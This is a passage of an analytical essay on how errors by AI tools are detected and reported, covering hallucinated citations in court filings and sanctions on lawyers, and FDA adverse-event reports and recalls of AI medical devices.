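Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare claims before July 2001 with claims after February 2003. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, while the rate of other claims showed no clear change. The hospital's average cost per lawsuit fell from about $406,000 before the programme to $228,000 after it began. Claims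 fell overall even though the later figures include claims that began because the hospital told a patient about an error.

The programme may not have caused all of this. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The hospital also employs its doctors and owns its insurer, so it can settle quickly, which many hospitals can't. But Goldenberg and Briones, who reviewed the study for other hospital doctors, note that Michigan resolved claims faster and cut its costs compared with 20 physician insurers.

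Kachalia and colleagues counted claims, so their study can't show whether staff reported more errors or made fewer. It does show that a public record can mislead, because the hospital had about 65% fewer lawsuits while it was telling patients more about its errors. Under the programme, the hospital usually settles in its own name, so its individual clinicians rarely appear in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.

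State apology laws are a weaker reform. They stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, and many cover only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used a national insurer's claims data covering most American doctors in one specialty. It found that the laws made doctors who don't regularly perform surgery more likely to be sued and had no substantial effect for surgeons. One explanation is that an apology alerts the patient to an error, and the patient's lawyer can then look for other evidence of it. Michigan's patients, by contrast, received an offer of money along with the admission. As in Michigan, the data measure claims, so they don't show whether doctors disclosed more errors.

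Over 95% of the safety events documented in medical records never enter hospitals' official reports, according to an estimate cited in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians can find unreported errors through chart review, which means reading the records and looking for errors themselves. In the 2025 study, physicians read 300 ambulance charts of children in cardiac arrest and found 34 overdoses of adrenaline and 68 late doses. Each short chart took an expert more than ten minutes, so hospitals can usually review only a sample.

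### Errors the professional does not notice

Immunity can encourage people to report only the errors they know about. A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude can see the error on the instruments or hear about it from a controller, but a doctor can't report a false line in an AI-written note without having noticed it. Michigan's hospital could likewise disclose only the errors its investigators found.

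For such errors, the high-altitude control centres are a better model than the NASA scheme. Their software compares the distance between two aircraft with a fixed standard, whether or not the controller has noticed a problem. Software can check for some AI errors in a similar way, such as by looking up a cited case, but most clinical notes have no such standard to check against. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, therefore recommend exploring automated data collection alongside reports from people.

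AI can also speed up chart reviews. Trujillo and colleagues combined a language model with fixed medical rules, and their system caught 31 of the 34 overdoses and 60 of the 68 late doses in under a minute per chart. It wrongly flagged 18 other charts for late doses, so a clinician would still need to check the results.

When a professional notices an AI error, reporting it may be easier than reporting a mistake that was entirely their own, because part of the blame falls on the software. But reporting it may also mean admitting that they signed something without checking it. Immunity for the professional wouldn't protect the software's maker, which may have its own reasons not to disclose the error.

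A single report can be worth more when the error came from software, because other users of the same tool may face the same fault. The crew that just missed the mountain in 1974 had information that another airline's crew needed, and a hospital that catches an AI scribe inventing a treatment has information that other hospitals need. But a reporting system has to record which tool and version made the error if its warnings are to be useful. NASA's scheme won the industry's support partly by leaving out the make and model of the aircraft. An AI reporting system that left out the equivalent details would have trouble tracing a fault to its source.

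## Court decisions on fabricated and misused legal citations

Courts have produced the fullest public record of AI errors, although they run no scheme for reporting them. Briefs are signed and public, and the opponent's lawyer has the means and motive to check them. If a citation is false, the judge may write a public order about it, so the error can become public even if the person who made it never reports it.

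### From filing to sanction

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers filed a brief in reply in March 2023. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, counted seven nonexistent cases in that brief and called this the first high-profile incident of its kind in the federal courts. The citation for one of the seven, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, led to a different case, and the brief listed a real judge as a member of the panel that had supposedly decided *Varghese*.

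Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They filed what looked like excerpts from the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those as well. The lawyer who had done the research explained this only after Castel threatened sanctions. In June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). All of this took less than four months.

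*Fletcher*, which Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote for the Fifth Circuit in February 2026, concerned errors that are harder to spot. A trial judge had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing without a proper investigation, and the firm appealed. Heather Hersh, another lawyer at the firm, signed the reply brief, which contained 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misrepresentations of law or fact. Most of the quotations were attached to real cases, so checking only that the cases existed would not have exposed them.

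The court raised the problem itself, about three months after Hersh filed the brief. An opponent normally gets no chance to answer a reply brief in writing, so the judges and their staff were the main check on its citations. Hersh first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The court searched the free databases she named and couldn't find the quotations in any. When the judges asked directly about AI, she admitted using it but said it had only helped her organise and tidy her arguments. They didn't believe her and ordered her to pay $2,500.

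Her side still won the appeal, because the court had already cancelled the $33,000 award. The asylum seekers in *LNU v. Blanche* also won in the Ninth Circuit, even though their lawyers had cited two invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects these decisions, told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A count of lost cases would therefore miss some of the errors.

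### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin started his database in April 2025. He includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, although he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported 2,203 cases in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. This is called a *misrepresentation*, and finding one usually requires reading the source.

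The most detailed American breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It downloaded the database on 12 October and found 1,492 American entries, including 885 for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026, with one more undated. Vaquill's worldwide total of 2,184 is close to Demir's. Its count of 225 American lawyers' entries from before 2026 is also roughly in line with the figure of 239 that Elrod took from the database in February 2026 for *Fletcher*.

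Many entries in Charlotin's database record no punishment. Of 50 decisions listed from 31 March to 8 April 2026, 16 ended in a warning and three show a monetary penalty, one of them for a dollar. People without a lawyer filed the papers in 35 of the 50, so the database should not be described as a list of sanctioned lawyers.

Charlotin tagged 23 of the same 50 decisions as containing a misrepresentation, and in 19 of those the court had also found an invented source or quotation. An obvious fake probably often prompts a judge to read the rest of the brief more carefully. If so, a brief that misuses only real cases is much more likely to escape notice, and the figure of 933 understates how common misrepresentation is compared with fabrication. Fifty decisions from nine days are a small sample, but the Ninth Circuit also wrote in *LNU* that lawyers and judges are more likely to overlook this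 kind of inaccuracy.

The decisions are a poor guide to which AI tools fail. A judge deciding whether a signer checked a brief has little need to know which program, or which version of it, wrote the brief. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 entries for lawyers' cases list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common name among the rest, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, for example, a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer from the case without pay.

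### Why the counts are not a rate

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, estimates an error rate of about 0.002%. It divides about 955 American cases with documented hallucinations by the 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023. As Clio acknowledges, the numerator includes only errors that somebody caught. The denominator is also too large, because it includes cases in which nobody used AI.

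Researchers have only begun to measure how much AI is used in court filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, in four state courts. Signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The researchers calibrated their method partly on filings from Charlotin's database. Calibration matters because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. Even a perfect estimate for complaints wouldn't supply the missing denominator, since most legal citations appear in later motions and briefs.

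Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 British cases by late October, including suspected ones. The United States has about five times Britain's population and about 15 times as many entries in Charlotin's database. Americans may sue more or use AI more carelessly, but Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is more accessible there.

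### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a court or opponent attributed errors to a lawyer's proven or suspected use of AI. She read the orders and identified the 129 firms and government offices where the lawyers worked. Half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy that don't divide neatly into two sides.

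Most American law firms are small, so even a random list of firms would include many small ones. Their prevalence in these cases therefore doesn't establish that small firms make more AI errors. The imbalance between plaintiffs and defendants is harder to dismiss, because an ordinary lawsuit has both, yet plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for nearly twice as many cases. The two findings may partly reflect the same pattern, since small practices often represent individual plaintiffs, while companies and insurers hire larger firms to defend them.

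The limited evidence on use gives little support to the explanation that small firms use AI more. Hicks cites a 2026 Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students hired for the summer, mostly by larger firms) said they used AI at work.

Weaker checking fits several of the cases better. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and thin support staff in small practices. In *LNU*, law graduates who weren't yet licensed wrote the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. But a large staff doesn't guarantee careful checking. *Short-sighted*, from the newsletter misaligned bits, cites a Financial Times report that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, told a bankruptcy court that a major filing contained AI hallucinations. At least five of its partners were working on the case.

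Small firms may also be more likely to be caught. A solo lawyer suing a corporation often faces a defence firm with enough staff to check every citation, and the corporation pays for that work. Two small firms opposing each other may both skip the checking. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, according to Steptoe. The first discovery also leads to others. After finding the problems in *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit found five citations to nonexistent cases in two other appeals by the same lawyer. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appear in more than one case, including one with four cases in 30 days.

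Verifying every citation in a random sample of briefs from firms of different sizes would separate these explanations. If small firms' briefs contained more errors, the likely cause would be weaker checking or heavier use. If the error rates were similar, the difference would lie in who gets caught. Pfefferkorn's sample can't settle this because all the cases in it had already come to a court's attention. I expect weaker checking to explain a good part of the pattern, but how much is unknown.

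People representing themselves are the most common filers in the American entries. Pfefferkorn left out 160 of their cases, and they remain the majority in Vaquill's later count. They often can't afford a lawyer or a commercial legal database. They may also use AI more, since KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that signs of AI drafting were especially common among them. They have no law licence to lose, but a court can dismiss their case or make them pay the other side's costs.

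### What courts charge for a cover-up

Judges often treat an attempt to hide the error more harshly than the error itself. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in *LNU*, where it fined each of the two lawyers $2,500 and imposed a six-month suspension from practising before that court, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

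The *LNU* lawyers found the invented cases themselves, which gave them an unusually good chance to admit the error. Instead, one of them asked the court to replace the cases with two real ones that had similar names. Neither real case supported the point in the brief, so the correction replaced fabricated citations with misrepresented ones. The errors might never have come to light if the judges had granted both sides' earlier request to decide the appeal without oral argument.

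According to Vaquill, the lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, similarly deleted fake cases but left the statements of law that those cases had supported, and the court called this a cover-up. The monetary total was $110,204.38, the largest that Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer. The median was $3,000 among the entries for American lawyers that had a dollar figure. Such totals can include the opponent's legal fees as well as penalties, so they don't show how much was for dishonesty.

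Lawyers who admit the error seem to get some credit. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit thanked a lawyer for her candour about using AI and failing to check it, but still sanctioned her. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 sanction cases in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* and found that judges in many of them described admitting AI use as the simplest way to avoid or reduce punishment.

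This discount encourages lawyers to confess more after a judge asks about a citation than before. A lawyer who notices a fake case in her own brief faces the same choice as the mechanic with the false maintenance entry. If nobody else is likely to spot it, the expected penalty for staying silent can be lower than even the reduced penalty for confessing. Once a judge has asked, the error is nearly certain to be discovered, and she can expect a much smaller penalty if she admits it. This does not easily explain why the lawyers in *Fletcher* and *LNU* continued to deny or minimise AI use even then. They may have hoped the judges would believe them, or worried about their clients, insurers and state bars.

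The size of the reduction for self-reporting is also hard to predict. The judge in *Withers* removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from appearing in her district for two years. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that responded to false citations with only a reminder to take care, although one judge objected and wanted sanctions. A fixed reduction for lawyers who report an error before anyone asks would be closer to the scheme that Kaplow and Shavell proposed.

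### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", but the number of cases Charlotin logged worldwide fell by about a fifth between the first and third quarters of that year, when people were probably using AI for more of their legal work. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, which was only a little more than half over. Late decisions may still raise the earlier totals.

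Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Fear of sanctions may have led lawyers to check more carefully. The count would also fall if judges grew tired of writing about the problem and ignored bad citations, or if lawyers began misusing real cases instead of citing invented ones, which would not make briefs much more accurate.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough test of whether sanctions deter. Lawyers risk their licences and reputations and often hear about other lawyers' punishments, so if sanctions were a strong deterrent, lawyers' share of the cases should fall. In Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025, lawyers accounted for 42% of the American cases involving either group. In Vaquill's data, after another year of well-publicised sanctions, their share had barely changed, at 40%. The test would miss a real deterrent effect if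 lawyers' use of AI had grown much faster than that of people who represent themselves, and nobody has measured that.

Getting caught did not deter some lawyers. Months before Hersh filed the brief in *Fletcher*, a magistrate judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly and warned her against doing it again. Masnick describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. These repeat cases are one-sided evidence, because a lawyer who was caught once and has checked every citation since would not appear in a second order.

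### New rules on checking citations

Several states have adopted or proposed rules more explicit than a general duty to be accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a new Florida rule requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Demir describes a Texas proposal under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and its state bar has proposed writing a duty to verify citations into the ethics rule on candour.

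The Fifth Circuit rejected a rule that would have made filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the output. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court posted a reminder on its website instead.

One advantage of a duty to verify over a duty to disclose AI use is that it covers false citations from any source. The person signing a filing can comply without knowing whether a junior colleague used a chatbot. The words "accurately cited" in the Florida rule also seem to cover misrepresentations of real cases, which a search for the case name would miss.

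These rules probably won't expose many more errors by themselves. They take away an excuse from lawyers and make punishment easier to justify, but they don't give anyone a new reason to check the brief after the lawyer signs it. Some lawyers will sign the verification as casually as they now sign the brief. If courts want to find more errors, they will have to check more citations themselves, perhaps with software.

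### Errors that never reach an order

Much legal work never comes before a judge. A contract usually cites few cases, and a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble unless the parties fall out years later. An advice letter is confidential, and its reader often hired a lawyer because they couldn't judge the law themselves. If a lawsuit settles before a judge rules on a brief with an invented case, the brief may remain on the public docket, but Charlotin has no decision to collect.

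Even in a contested case, an opponent looks for only some kinds of error. Lawyers gain by exposing a fake case, but pointing out a good argument that the other side's AI left out would help the other side. Ethics rules require them to do so only in narrow circumstances, chiefly for binding precedent. Court orders should therefore mention omissions much less often than briefs contain them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* makes a related point about documents that a lawyer signs without contributing any judgment. It is easier for a court to check whether a cited case exists than to prove that nobody thought about the strategy.

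Invented facts also take more work to find than invented cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal to the state's highest court. Searching a legal database won't reveal that kind of fabrication, so someone has to compare the brief with the trial record.

Judges make AI errors too, and the usual checks on lawyers work less well on judges. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge's order relied on fake citations. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, a common practice in busy courts, and an appeals court threw it out in 2025. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes this as apparently the first known ruling in which a judge sided with someone who seemed to rely on AI-invented cases. The same year, federal judges in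 New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew error-filled orders after lawyers questioned them, and later acknowledged that staff members had used AI.

The party who benefits from an order that cites nonexistent cases has little reason to point out the error, and a lawyer may hesitate to accuse a judge who will decide the rest of the case. Rule 11 covers the people who file papers, so it doesn't penalise judges. The losing party can appeal, but that takes money and time, and someone without a lawyer may not realise that the cases don't exist.

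## Adverse-event reports and recalls of medical AI devices

Courts learn of AI errors mainly because one side gains by exposing the other's. Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting. Makers of medical devices, and to a lesser extent hospitals, must report when a device may have hurt a patient, and the FDA publishes the reports it receives. This could catch errors that no opponent is looking for, but most reports about AI devices describe ordinary equipment trouble, and some large categories of diagnostic AI have hardly any reports.

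### How a report reaches the public

Suppose a tool that flags possible bleeding on brain scans misses a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the duty to report depends on who learns of an event and how serious it was.

| Who learns of it | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that hurt nobody | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
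| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Tells FDA and manufacturer | Tells manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Voluntary | 10 working days |
| Importer | Tells FDA and manufacturer | Tells FDA and manufacturer | Tells manufacturer, if a repeat could be serious | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Tells FDA | Tells FDA | Tells FDA, if a repeat could be serious | 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent dangers |
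| Doctor's office or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

If the radiologist spots a bleed that the tool missed, it is a near miss and the hospital doesn't have to report it. If the hospital complains to the manufacturer anyway, the manufacturer must log the complaint and decide whether it describes a reportable malfunction, meaning that the device failed to perform as intended and a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A missed bleed could kill someone. But if the manufacturer said the tool would find 90% of bleeds, it can argue that the tool performed as intended, because one miss in ten was expected. Whether the miss is reported to the FDA then depends on how the manufacturer classifies its own product's failure.

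The FDA posts the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million reports a year and, before posting them, deletes trade secrets, personal details and anything that identifies the reporter or the hospital. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a new system, AEMS, in May 2026, but in August The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly.

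A company doesn't admit fault by filing a report. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* cites a regulation that lets the company still deny that its device caused the event. This reduces the legal risk of reporting, but patients' lawyers can still read the reports, and the law firm Reed Smith points out that plaintiffs' experts can use the new system.

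*Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a study of device adverse-event reports submitted between September 2019 and December 2022. More than a million of them, nearly 30%, were late or lacked valid dates.

Some manufacturers also summarise many events in one report. The FDA said it had ended an earlier version of this practice in 2019, but Kenner (2026) writes in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that it continued through unpublished exemptions. He cites research in the medical journal BMJ that found 57% of the summary reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. These figures are for medical devices in general, not just those with AI.

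### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first systematic assessment of MAUDE's records on AI. It links 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Most of these reports concern two products. bioMérieux's laboratory system for identifying microbes accounts for 319, mostly about misidentifications, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor accounts for 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table doesn't support the 98% figure, since its four largest product types add up to 776 reports, or 82%.

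A product with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. The two companies may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE has no figures on how often people use each device. One complaint about the glucose monitor came from a customer who had used an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital monitoring platform has only two reports, but both were for failing to send an emergency alert to the right people.

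The companies classed 91% of the 943 reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Neither death appears to have involved the device. In one injury report, a patient received a false negative from HeartFlow, which models blood flow in the heart's arteries, and later needed urgent treatment for chest pain. HeartFlow traced the error to a human analyst. The categories don't separate the algorithm's mistakes from the staff's, so counting AI failures requires reading the narratives.

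All 943 reports lack the location of the event, as do 90% of reports on devices in general. This is partly because the form's location field is in a section for hospitals and importers, while manufacturers file most of the reports. About 73% also don't record whether the original complaint came from a health professional, and 32% have no event date. These gaps are serious for AI. A model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients, and nobody can see that pattern without the location.

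### Errors that are not malfunctions

Fuller forms would still miss many AI errors, because MAUDE collects individual events and some errors are apparent only across many patients. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily failed, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients with that score are ill, the device is badly miscalibrated.

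The doctors who treat those 100 patients may never notice. A doctor who saw three of them and found two healthy would have little reason to complain, because that would happen about 10% of the time even with a perfectly calibrated device.

Drift is hard to report for the same reason. A hospital's patients may come to differ from those in the training data, as when doctors treating slimmer older men use a model trained on obese younger men. The relationship between symptoms and disease may also change, for instance when a hospital moves an admissions tool into intensive care. In both cases the software runs as designed, and the failure has no specific date.

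Bias against a group of patients can look equally normal. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer tool that reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for pale patients. One false alarm wouldn't reveal the bias. Someone would have to compare patients with similar moles but different skin colours.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report every quarter on major changes in a model's training data or conditions of use, and check whether the model treats similar patients alike. But a manufacturer may not know that its customers' patients have changed. And in Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies that must disclose what they find have less reason to look. Such a rule would probably have to require the tests as well as the disclosure.

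### Bad data and misuse

MAUDE is better at capturing broken equipment and misuse. Between January 2015 and October 2021, it received 266 reports on devices that demonstrably used machine learning. Problems getting data into the device made up 82% of them, and only 25 reports mainly concerned wrong results from an algorithm. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, with faults such as scans that stopped midway and scanner arms that moved without a command.

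Only 18 reports mainly concerned how people used the device, but ten of them (56%) involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of the reports about faults in the device. This comparison probably exaggerates the danger of misuse, because manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody but seldom learn of users' harmless mistakes.

Five of the reports came from people who had heart attacks around the time a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular rhythms and can't detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer called these use errors. The device had worked as intended, but its readings still misled users, and at least one owner put off going to hospital because of them.

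### Devices with no reports

*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, looked at AI that comes as stand-alone software. It found no adverse-event reports or recalls in ten categories covering 244 authorised devices. The largest category, with 83 devices, is software that sorts scans so that radiologists see urgent ones first. Babic and colleagues list two reports in that category, so the count of zero is slightly too low, but two is still implausibly few, since even an algorithm with 95% accuracy is wrong in one case out of 20.

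Hardian Health concludes that manufacturers and users aren't reporting errors, because it thinks these devices are unlikely to be perfectly safe or entirely unused. Some errors go unreported partly because the rules don't require a report. If a radiologist overrules a wrong alert and prevents any injury, the hospital has no duty to report the error to anyone.

A few manufacturers do report small problems. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system, filed over 90 reports of problems that it resolved without a recall, and HeartFlow reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. This makes their records look worse than those of competitors that report nothing. Arlen and Kraakman describe the same problem for a company that uncovers more of its employees' wrongdoing by monitoring them.

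### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate a path between two points. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight adverse-event reports about TruDi in its roughly three years without AI, seven describing malfunctions and one an injury. The agency has since received at least 100.

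At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. In most cases the system had allegedly shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused the injuries. The company is right that an individual report cannot show what caused an injury, but the increase in reports still needs an explanation. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, or roughly nine times as many a year. The FDA's files also hold more records for devices overall, but only about twice as many a year for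 2022 to 2025 as for 2018 to 2020.

Wider use could account for much of the rest of the increase. If surgeons used TruDi several times as often after 2021, reports would have risen even with each operation as safe as before. Reuters does not give the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives more than one report about the same incident.

Even if the system became less safe, the AI may not be the cause. A navigation system's basic function is to track instruments, and the machine learning seems to have been used for something else. Investigators would need the number of operations and logs showing which software version and features each surgeon used.

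Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on products from the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. That count is a poor estimate of AI failures because it may include software faults that have nothing to do with AI and miss failures where the person filing the report didn't know that AI was involved.

Manufacturers usually know more, but outsiders can't easily check their explanations. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them, concluded that the device had missed only one, and declined to explain every case in full. The FDA has also lost some of the people who could challenge such a conclusion. Its main unit for testing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 staff in early 2025. The unit's scientists tried to break the models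 and checked whether they deteriorated over time.

### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report. It means a manufacturer has corrected or removed a product that violates FDA law, whereas anyone can submit a report on suspicion alone. A recall also applies to every affected copy of the product. The FDA grades recalls by danger, from class I, where serious injury or death is reasonably likely, to class III, where injury is unlikely. A recalled device can stay on the market, because the correction may be a software update.

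Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* reports that 60 of the devices had 182 recalls between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function led to 44.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route, called 510(k). To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new trial on patients.

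Some recalls of AI devices are for faults unrelated to the AI. AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had 113 recalls, of which 85 involved software. The others included recalls for a probe handle that could crack and for lubricating grease that left spots on head scans.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Dai's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes the researchers' suggestion that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Large companies probably also sell more copies of each device, which gives more users a chance to find a fault. The association adds that public companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, which fits the sales explanation at least as well as the investor one.

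Dai and his colleagues also connected recalls with missing clinical validation. About 78% of the recalled devices from established public companies lacked validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies. To find out whether validation prevents recalls, researchers also need to know how many of the devices that weren't recalled lacked it.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with no information on clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies. But the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true risk could be slightly lower or more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues call this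 an association and recommend better clinical validation, which may be good advice, though their result only weakly supports it.

Stricter review before approval also doesn't prevent most problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices of all kinds, which face tougher scrutiny than most AI products. More than a third of those approved over the past decade later had serious recalls, and the researchers found no major characteristic that consistently predicted which devices would be recalled.

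Reports and recalls tend to involve the same products. Of the 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 36 had adverse-event reports. Companies recalled 14 of those 36 and 26 of the other 655. Reports may have alerted the companies to faults, or widely used devices may have more of both.

A company can also improve a model through a routine software update without calling it a recall, and Dai's count leaves such updates out. This gap in recall records matters especially for AI because, if a model slowly loses accuracy and its maker retrains it, the episode may appear in neither MAUDE nor the recall database.

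### Software outside the FDA's reach

These rules apply only to medical devices. Under federal law, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so the maker's claims matter as much as what the program can do. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative and record-keeping software and some programs that advise clinicians. It excludes these advice programs only if they don't analyse medical images or signals and they let clinicians review the basis for their recommendations, so that clinicians don't have to rely mainly on the software.

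The tool that reads brain scans is a device under this test, but an AI scribe that only drafts notes probably isn't, so the reporting duty wouldn't apply to it. A scribe that also proposed diagnoses would be more likely to count as a device, though it might still be excluded if the doctor could check its reasoning.

A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't regulated as a medical device because its maker doesn't market it for medical use, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. A company that sold a chatbot to patients as a way to diagnose themselves would have a weaker case for avoiding regulation, since the exclusion for advice covers only software for health professionals.

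MAUDE therefore contains little about AI that writes text. Of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, only two used generative AI. The database can't show how often scribes and chatbots invent facts or leave them out, so researchers have to learn that from audits.

### What hospitals report in confidence

Staff who notice a scribe's mistakes can still report them inside the hospital. The hospital can then share the reports with a *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed outside body that analyses errors from many hospitals. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally makes information privileged if a hospital assembles it for one of these organisations and sends it to them. The hospital and the organisation must also keep it confidential.

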